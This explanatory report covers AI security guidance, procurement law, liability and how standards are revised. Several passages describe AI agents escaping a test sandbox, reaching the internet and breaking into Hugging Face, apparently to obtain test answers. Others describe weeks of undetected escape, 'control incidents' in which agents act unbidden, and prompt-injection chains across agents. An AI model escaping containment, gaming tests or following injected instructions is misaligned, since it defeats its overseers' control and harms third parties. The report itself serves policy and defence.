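A government can require security from its suppliers without regulating anyone else. Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI it buys. The framework must address risks such as data poisoning, tampering and theft, and build on existing material, including NIST's publications. The department must then incorporate the framework into its procurement rules, so that it applies to companies through their contracts.

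In this way, a control that NIST calls optional could become a condition of sale. A company could refuse it only by giving up the contract. Congress left most of the details to the department, so the rule's force also depends on what the department writes into its contracts.

The European standard EN 304 223 spreads between companies in a similar way, because an organisation that follows it has to vet its outside providers and components. A software vendor that has never heard of the standard may therefore receive a long questionnaire from a hospital that follows it. The vendor has no duty to answer, but it may lose the sale if it doesn't.

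A contract can also make a recommendation compulsory. The standard only recommends that developers share their test results with system operators. The hospital could add a clause requiring the vendor to hand over the results at least ten working days before releasing each major update. If the vendor withheld them, the hospital could claim damages or end the contract, depending on its terms, without having to show that the vendor had been careless.

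A clause such as "the supplier shall comply with EN 304 223" is much less useful, because it doesn't settle whether the supplier has to follow the 23 provisions that use only "should", and it leaves the parties to argue about how many attacks a system has to withstand. The hospital would do better to pick the ten or so provisions it cares about most and write down what evidence it expects for each.

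Contracts generally protect only the parties that sign them. If a vendor's chatbot leaks a hospital's patient records, the patients usually can't enforce the vendor's contract with the hospital.

### Can ignoring guidance be negligence?

Patients might sue for negligence instead. In most common-law countries they would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused their loss. Courts can treat published guidance as evidence of what a reasonable company would do. But a court may decide that a recommended control made no sense for that company, or that the company should have done more than the guidance recommends.

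A company can't defend itself just by pointing out that its competitors are no better. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs lacked working radios that would have warned the crews of the weather. Few tugs carried such radios at the time. Similarly, most UK businesses have no AI security practices, but a court could still find such a company careless.

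The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. In the earlier example of an onboarding system, a control cost more than the company's own expected loss from a leak, but less than the combined expected loss of the company and the applicants. On Hand's test, the company would be negligent if it left the control out, even though leaving it out saved the company money. Courts don't apply the test mechanically, but it shows how liability can make a company count other people's losses.

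Causation may be a bigger obstacle, because the claimant usually has to show that the missing control would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Tests by Ma and colleagues give a rough illustration. If neither defence makes an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed, the filter DataFilter would have stopped 37% of the adaptive attacks that succeeded against an undefended agent, and Progent, which limits what the agent can do, would have stopped 85%. On those figures, a company that hadn't installed DataFilter could argue that the attack would probably have worked anyway. That argument would be much weaker for a company that hadn't limited its agent's permissions. A real case would involve a particular attack and a different agent, so experts would have to argue about how far the figures applied.

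Guidance can also protect a defendant. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence to some claims if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's SP 800-53. This gives companies a reason to adopt the whole framework and keep records of doing so. But a person harmed by a breach may get no compensation if the company followed a framework that was inadequate.

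### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack its AI agents carried out in July. OpenAI had been testing the cyber skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to KQED, the models exploited an unknown flaw and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to their test.

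The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and for several weeks missed signs that agents had escaped. The case is pending. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

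The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It doesn't allege negligence.

In the first nine paragraphs of the complaint, the state compares OpenAI's conduct with the company's own statements and policies, and doesn't cite any published security guidance. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, and that the company broke its own internal policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public.

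The state could have found relevant guidance. The European standard requires developers to keep separate environments for development, backed by technical controls, and the Five Eyes agencies recommended testing agents in closed environments two months before the attack. Either document could help show what precautions experts already expected. But a deception case is simpler to base on broken promises, because the state doesn't need to persuade a judge that OpenAI should have followed a document it never agreed to follow.

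The same reasoning could apply to a much smaller company that advertises compliance with the UK code. If it has done only half of what the code requires, the advertisement may be misleading even though the code is voluntary. Unfortunately, this gives companies an incentive to make no such claim, though a company that makes none may still be liable in other ways.

The possible penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Ten misleading statements, each counted once, would bring the total to $50,000, while counting one violation for each of 100,000 misled customers would bring it to $500 million. The state is also asking that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and these remedies could matter more than the penalties.

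Another California law enforces developers' own commitments more directly. Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain in it how they incorporate national and international standards. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim. Because the law holds developers to what they wrote, a developer with a vague framework faces less legal risk than one that made precise promises.

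Florida's suit against OpenAI includes two counts of negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, but it concerns harm to ChatGPT's users rather than the security of OpenAI's systems. Four non-profits suing five AI companies argue in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that no reliable method exists to control the companies' most advanced systems. If a court agreed, following all published guidance might not be enough, because the reasonable precaution could be not to build the system yet.

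### How would anyone check?

However a control becomes binding, someone has to check whether it is in place. For EN 304 223, ETSI leaves this to the specification TS 104 216, which Wired-Gov described in January 2026 as still in development.

ETSI's earlier specification for consumer devices, TS 103 701, suggests how such an assessment could work. The manufacturer declares which provisions it meets and gives testers the technical details. The testers check whether the documented design satisfies each provision, and then whether the product behaves as the manufacturer described.

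The same method would suit the AI standard's requirement that developers protect models from attacks by customers who send automated queries. Suppose a developer declares a limit of 60 queries a minute per customer. The tester first considers whether this limit would much slow someone trying to copy the model, then sends 200 queries in a minute and counts the replies. If 150 come back, the control has failed. If only 60 do, the tester should still check how easily one person can open many accounts, because 50 accounts would allow 3,000 queries a minute.

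An assessment also goes out of date. If the developer retrains its model a month later, the limit on queries probably still works, but any prompt injection test results may no longer apply. A customer who receives a certificate should check that it names the model version they are using.

Compulsory rules don't always require outside inspection. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance before they put them on the market. Some biometric systems need outside assessment, but their providers can avoid it by fully applying harmonised standards. An authority might look closely at the recruitment firm's controls only after someone complained.

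### Should baseline controls be compulsory?

California's complaint contains one of the better arguments for compulsory controls. California objects that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Hugging Face wasn't buying anything from OpenAI, so it couldn't have required a better testing environment by contract or chosen a safer supplier. A rule could prevent some of the harm before a victim has to sue for compensation.

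Compulsory controls would also help companies that already take security seriously. If one vendor spends £50,000 a year on controls and its competitor spends nothing, the competitor can charge less, and most customers can't see the difference in security. A legal minimum removes part of that advantage.

The main argument against making controls compulsory is that nobody has shown which AI controls reduce incidents. A compulsory filter might stop the attacks on a fixed list and few others, and the money spent on it could have paid for something better. Compulsory controls would also burden small firms more. A fixed compliance cost of £30,000 is 3% of revenue for a firm that earns £1 million a year, and 0.003% for one that earns £1 billion.

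Mistakes in guidance also become harder to correct once lawmakers make it binding. If Parliament had enacted the UK's draft code of May 2024, for example, developers would have had a legal duty to validate public training data, which many of them probably couldn't have fulfilled. The government dropped that duty from the voluntary code within eight months, but changing a law would have taken much longer.

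The UK has found a reasonable compromise for connected devices such as cameras and smart speakers. In 2018 it published a voluntary code of 13 guidelines, which ETSI turned into a European standard in 2020. Since April 2024, UK law has required only three of these practices: manufacturers may not use universal default passwords, must tell people how to report security flaws, and must state how long they will provide security updates. All three are cheap and easy to check, and they don't depend on how the device works.

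The AI code went from publication to European standard in less than a year, and some of its provisions would also work as legal requirements. A duty to publish a way of reporting vulnerabilities would work well, since an inspector could check it in minutes and it would make sense for almost any model. A duty to keep logs would work too, although lawmakers would have to specify how long to keep them and how to protect the personal data in them. The duty to withstand attacks is not yet suitable, because two competent testers could still disagree about whether a company had met it.

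## Why is the guidance revised so often, and how?

If a legislature copied today's AI security guidance into law, parts of it would probably be out of date within two years. NIST published two editions of its attack taxonomy between January 2024 and March 2025, and has now drafted a third. Singapore's cyber agency published an addendum on AI agents in June 2026 and helped write another document on them in November. Authors usually revise such guidance because companies have started building a new kind of system, readers have found problems in a draft, or something has gone badly wrong.

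### New kinds of system

NIST's taxonomy gives security teams common names for attacks on AI. Its editions differ mainly in how much they cover systems that can act as well as answer questions:

| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | Draft of the next edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2024 | March 2025 | 9 November 2026 |
| AI agents | No separate section | A section on their security | The main focus, with an index of attacks on them |
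| Name for typing malicious instructions into a model | Direct prompt injection | Direct prompting attack | Open to comment |
| Series | AI 100-2 | AI 100-2 | SP 2400-102 |

The 2023 edition already covered chatbots, including attacks that hide instructions in a web page. Attacks on agents need more names because one attack can pass through several steps. Suppose a travel company's agent reads a hotel's website, saves a note about the hotel and books a room the next day. A hidden instruction on the website could change the note, and the note could change the booking. A second agent might then pay the hotel because it trusts the first. "Indirect prompt injection" describes the hidden instruction on the website, but the company also needs names for the altered note and the misplaced trust between agents, since different controls would stop them.

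According to NIST (2026), the new index accompanies a general index of attacks, and both are meant to let other documents refer to a particular attack precisely. This should help auditors, because a tester can cite an entry to specify which kind of prompt injection they tried, instead of writing only "we tried prompt injection".

Precise references only work if the entries keep their meaning. A company that searches its old threat models for "direct prompting attack" won't find those that say "direct prompt injection". Someone who looks for the next edition under AI 100-2 may also miss it, because NIST has moved the document to a new series and now calls the old one "historical". Some wording will also change only because US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI.

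Hamin and four co-authors, who work at NIST, Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and the voice AI company ElevenLabs, are taking comments until 18 December. The keywords on the draft's web page include "chatbot" and "large language model" but no term for agents. This is a trivial oversight but a typical one, since people revising a document tend to rewrite the main text and forget the parts around it.

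A new edition also makes work for people who write other documents based on it. NIST's planned overlay for predictive AI matches controls to attacks in the 2025 edition, and the next edition could be final before the overlay is. Attacks on predictive models have probably changed the least, so NIST may need to do little more than update the references. NIST would have had much more to revise if it had written the overlay for agents first.

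### Comments on a draft

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2025) released a draft of its addendum on agents on 22 October 2025 and took comments until the end of December. It published version 1.0 on 17 June 2026. The agency still describes this final version on its website as an addendum "for public consultation", so readers could mistake it for the draft.

The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies, sent its comments the day before the deadline. AmChamSG's *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) is mostly favourable. The chamber was pleased that the agency had confirmed that the addendum was not mandatory. It then asked for several additions:

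| Subject | What the chamber asked for | What a useful answer would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tainted data | Ways to find it without building expensive new systems | A method that a small team could carry out with a diagram |
| Deciding what to trust | Pointers on how trust and criticality vary between companies | Examples from different industries |
| Priority of taint tracing | How important it is compared with other controls | A ranking, or a rule for when to use it |
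| "Adequate" human oversight | How to judge it, especially for decisions that nobody can reverse | A test that a company could fail |
| Fast agents | How people can oversee decisions made at machine speed | Limits on what an agent may do before someone looks |
| Governance | A reference to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI | One sentence and a citation |

Version 1.0 partly answers the question about priority by telling companies to start with the baseline controls. A company still has to decide how to divide its hours between tracing tainted data and testing the agent. The worked examples, such as opening bank accounts, also help meet the request for a cheap method, because anyone who can draw a workflow can imitate them. The chamber had already praised the case studies in the draft, so the examples don't show that its letter changed anything.

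The request about "adequate" oversight is the most valuable and the hardest to meet. The draft treated oversight partly as a response to an attack on OWASP's list of threats, in which someone overwhelms the people who approve an agent's actions. Adequate oversight therefore depends on the reviewers' workload as well as on having reviewers. A clerk who has to approve 60 payments an hour has a minute for each. If an attacker makes the agent request 600 an hour, she has six seconds for each and will probably approve them all or stop work.

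A general guide can't set how many seconds a reviewer should spend on each approval, since a S$20 refund needs less thought than a S$200,000 transfer. But it could tell each company to set a maximum number of approvals per hour and have the agent stop if it exceeds that number. An inspector could check this by sending too many requests. The chamber's suggestion of regular penetration tests, especially after a software update, would also help, because "adequate" would then mean that the reviewers caught the testers.

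The request for a reference to ISO/IEC 42001 would be the easiest to meet. Companies that already follow the standard could fit their agents into an existing system for assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks. The reference would do little for the security of a particular agent, though, because a company can document its reviews well and still give an agent far too many permissions. The agency would also have to keep another reference up to date.

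Consultation improves guidance mostly by revealing unclear wording, but it also favours people who have time to respond. The chamber wanted to avoid "entirely new, resource-intensive systems", which is a reasonable aim for its members. Customers whose data an agent might leak may prefer that a company buy the expensive system, but they rarely respond to consultations on taint tracing.

### Incidents

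An incident can force authors to write about a subject that none of their earlier documents dealt with properly. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though no criminal had told them to.

Three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, responded to this kind of incident in October with ten voluntary practices. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also helped to lead the 2023 guidelines on secure AI development. Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reported on the practices on 20 October, about three months after the break-in.

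| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Informing the public |

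In their introduction, the agencies refer only to "incidents" during training and evaluation, and name neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. That makes sense for a document that other companies are supposed to follow, and it avoids taking a position on facts that may end up in court. But the July break-in was very likely a major reason for it. Much of the advice corresponds to what reportedly went wrong:

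| What happened, or what California alleges | Advice from the three agencies |
|---|---|
| The models used an unknown flaw to get out | Expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently |
| They moved through OpenAI's research network | Give agents only the access they need, and use infrastructure once and discard it where possible |
| They reached a machine with internet access | Restrict connections to an approved list where possible, and send them through a monitored gateway |
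| OpenAI missed signs of the escape for several weeks | Monitor for unexpected activity, and test the monitors |
| The agents broke into another company | Coordinate with affected parties |

Following this advice wouldn't guarantee that an agent stays inside. If the gateway has an unknown flaw, a model that is good at finding flaws may find it. The advice to build ways of stopping agents quickly is useful because it still helps after the other measures have failed.

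### An incident without an attacker

The agencies needed a new term for what happened and chose "control incident." They define it as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or security measures. "Control" here means people's control over the agent, not a security control. If an attacker gave the instruction, for example through prompt injection, the agencies don't treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident.

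If the furniture wholesaler's agent emails the customer list to a stranger because of hidden text in an invoice, the cause is an attack. It is a control incident if the agent emails the list to a supplier because it decided by itself that this would settle a disputed delivery faster. Customers lose their privacy in both cases, but keeping hostile text away from the wholesaler's tools would fix only the first.

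NIST, NSA and CISA point out that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when Hugging Face suffered an ordinary break-in and OpenAI lost control of its agents. A control incident can also involve no hacking, such as when an agent moves machinery or spends money without permission.

This idea would fit poorly in NIST's attack taxonomy, which sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Those categories hardly apply to an agent trying to pass a test. The Five Eyes agencies had already included unintended behaviour among their five categories of risk in May. But they gave general advice on adopting agents, whereas a company in the middle of an incident needs to know whom to call and what to shut down.

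The definition will probably cause some trouble in practice. In the first hours, the wholesaler would know only that its agent had sent the list. Searching the logs for a hidden instruction might take days, and not finding one wouldn't prove there was none. It would be sensible to treat both kinds of incident the same way until the cause is clear.

Most of the new advice extends old advice. The agencies list ten measures under the first practice, on technical controls, and link eight of them to outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. The other two are telling agents clearly what they may and may not do, and writing a policy on how to respond to particular events, with software that enforces it. In NIST's overlays, too, familiar controls need new explanations more often than replacement.

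Version 1.0 is also unfinished, so the agencies will almost certainly have to revise it. They expect companies to score the severity of incidents and near-misses, but they list severity scores among their "Areas for Future Work". Until they publish a scale, one company could report an escaped agent to the government as a serious incident while another reports the same event as a near-miss. The agencies also leave for later how to safely use AI to test the defences of critical systems.

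### What about the victims?

Most of the ten practices are for the company that lost control of its agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that this leaves victims dangerously exposed. His criticism deserves an answer, although he co-founded Mitiga, which sells software and services for detecting and investigating attacks on cloud systems and would benefit if potential victims decided they needed more protection.

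The agencies recommend that developers coordinate with affected parties, and that they set up a channel for outside reports before any incident. The weakness is that both measures depend on the developer. Suppose a small web-hosting firm discovers that someone copied 3,000 of its files overnight. It can't use a developer's reporting channel if it doesn't know that an AI agent was responsible, or whose agent it was. If the developer hasn't noticed that its agent escaped, it won't know to contact the firm.

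Even after the two companies find each other, the firm needs answers that only the developer can give, such as which files the agent copied, whether it left a way back in, and whether the developer has deleted the files. The practices are voluntary, so a developer that fears a lawsuit could say as little as possible.

The web-hosting firm can still follow ordinary incident-response advice: preserve its logs, fix the vulnerability and change its passwords, whether the intruder was a person or an agent. Parnes is therefore most persuasive about informing victims. The next version could easily add a fixed deadline for telling victims and a list of what to tell them, but making these requirements binding would probably take legislation.

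Singapore's response to another incident shows that a government doesn't always need a new document immediately. A rogue agent's hack of an Australian government system in June 2026 led at least three members of Singapore's parliament to ask how their government was managing the risk, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). The ministry answered in October that existing guidelines already covered agents and that it was reviewing its safeguards, as reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026). It had received no reports of a similar attack on Singapore's agencies.

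On 6 November, less than five months after the addendum, the cyber agency and two other public bodies issued the *Joint Advisory by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026), on using personal AI agents safely. Its readers differ from those of the addendum, which is for organisations that run AI systems. Someone who lets an agent manage her email is unlikely to draw a workflow and trace taint through it.

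### Old references in a new standard

A new document can already be partly out of date. The European standard EN 304 223, which ETSI published in December 2025, cited the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, although the 2025 edition had been out for nine months. It also cited a 2022 draft of NIST's AI risk management framework, even though NIST had published the final version in January 2023.

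The standard grew out of the UK code, which probably explains why it cites the 2023 edition of the taxonomy. That edition was the latest when the UK government published its draft code in May 2024, and ETSI made few changes to the final text. This can't explain why the standard cites the 2022 draft of the framework, which was already obsolete when the UK government started its consultation. Someone probably copied that reference from an older document, and later reviewers concentrated on the provisions.

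These references do little direct harm, since a company can comply with the standard without following the cited documents. They are more likely to cause harm through threat modelling. A company that followed ETSI's reference to the 2023 edition for a list of attacks would find a lot about poisoning and prompt injection, but would miss the section on agents that NIST added in 2025. If it was building an agent, its threat model could leave out some of the worst threats.

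ETSI's rules allow dated references, for which only the cited edition applies, and undated references, for which the latest edition applies. An undated reference can't go out of date, but a revision to the cited document can change what the citing document requires without anyone reviewing the result. If a standard required companies to test for every attack in the latest edition of NIST's taxonomy, and NIST then added 30 attacks on agents, companies could immediately fall out of compliance.

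An undated reference is usually better for background reading, because nobody can fail an audit over it. A dated reference is fairer for anything a company must do, and the authors then have to check it regularly. One person with a list of the references could check them all in an afternoon before publication.

### Three designs that allow for change

Authors of guidance have found several ways to change some parts of it without disturbing the rest:

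| Design | Example | What is easy to change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable principles with a separate guide | Singapore's Guidelines and Companion Guide; the European standard and ETSI's guide | Suggested measures | New requirements have to wait |
| Dated editions | NIST's taxonomy; OWASP's top tens | Everything at once | Old references stop matching |
| Addenda | Singapore's addendum on agents | Advice on one new subject | Readers have to combine several documents |

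Keeping principles separate from measures works well as long as a new danger calls only for new measures. "Protect your infrastructure" was good advice before anyone had built an AI agent and will be good advice in 20 years. But a principle that never needs changing may also rule out almost nothing, so the useful content goes in the guide, and ETSI's guide can't contain requirements. If an incident showed that every developer needed a way to stop its agents within a minute, ETSI could quickly suggest this in the guide but would have to revise the standard to require it. National standards bodies would then need time to adopt the revision, as they did for the first version.

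Dated editions make it clear which text someone means. They also let authors remove advice that has turned out to be wrong, which is hard to do with an addendum. But numbers and names can change meaning between editions, as they have in OWASP's lists. Authors can avoid this by giving each item a permanent identifier and publishing the ranking separately. MITRE's numbered techniques work this way, which is one reason it can update ATLAS every month.

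An addendum is probably the best choice when a new kind of system appears and only some organisations use it. A Singaporean company without agents can ignore the addendum on agents, and an assessment based on the older documents remains valid. A company with agents has more to read, and some of the addendum's controls probably overlap with those in the Companion Guide. If the agency added another addendum every year, newcomers would soon need help working out what to read, and merging the documents into a new edition would eventually be easier on readers.

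### How often is too often?

Up-to-date guidance is worth more to organisations that would lose more in an attack. If an agency revises its guidance once a year, a good new control that is ready at a random time waits six months on average to be included. With quarterly revisions the average wait is six weeks, so organisations get the control four and a half months earlier. Suppose the control lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack from 4% to 2%. The earlier start is then worth $7,500 on average to a company that would lose $1 million in such an attack, and $150 to one that would lose $20,000.

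Against this, each revision takes time to deal with. Take a company that follows 60 controls and needs ten minutes to compare each one with the new text. When a control has changed, the company spends six hours updating its practice and records, and its auditor spends two hours testing the result. The yearly cost depends on how the authors make their changes:

| Revisions in a year | Hours comparing texts | Hours updating and retesting | Total |
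|---|---|---|---|
| One, changing 12 controls | 10 | 96 | 106 |
| Four, each changing three different controls | 40 | 96 | 136 |
| The same four, with a list of changes | 2 | 96 | 98 |
| Four, each changing the same 12 controls | 40 | 384 | 424 |

If each revision comes with a reliable list of changes, four small revisions cost companies no more than one large one. Repeatedly rewriting the same controls is expensive, because companies have to redo work they have just finished. This is a good reason to keep untested advice optional until it settles. The UK government was probably right to leave red teaming out of its code, since a requirement based on immature methods would have needed several corrections.

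Auditors can't adapt as quickly because they have to train staff, write new test procedures and treat customers consistently. After the 2022 revision of ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard on managing information security, certified organisations had three years to switch to the new edition. NIST published two editions of its attack taxonomy during that time. If AI security certificates allowed such a long transition, a customer in 2028 could receive a valid certificate based on a list of attacks from before most companies used agents.

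With a much shorter transition, a supplier might never have a current certificate, for example if its assessment took four months and the guidance changed every three. About a year seems reasonable for ordinary changes, with exceptions for the few urgent ones. Customers would also need to check the edition on each certificate, because a supplier that passed in 2026 may have met tougher requirements than a competitor that passed in 2025.

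Customers can deal with part of this in their contracts. A hospital could name the edition its chatbot supplier must follow and give the supplier 12 months to adopt the next one. It could separately require the supplier to act on urgent security warnings within a few days, since an agent already inside somebody else's network could do damage before the next edition comes out.
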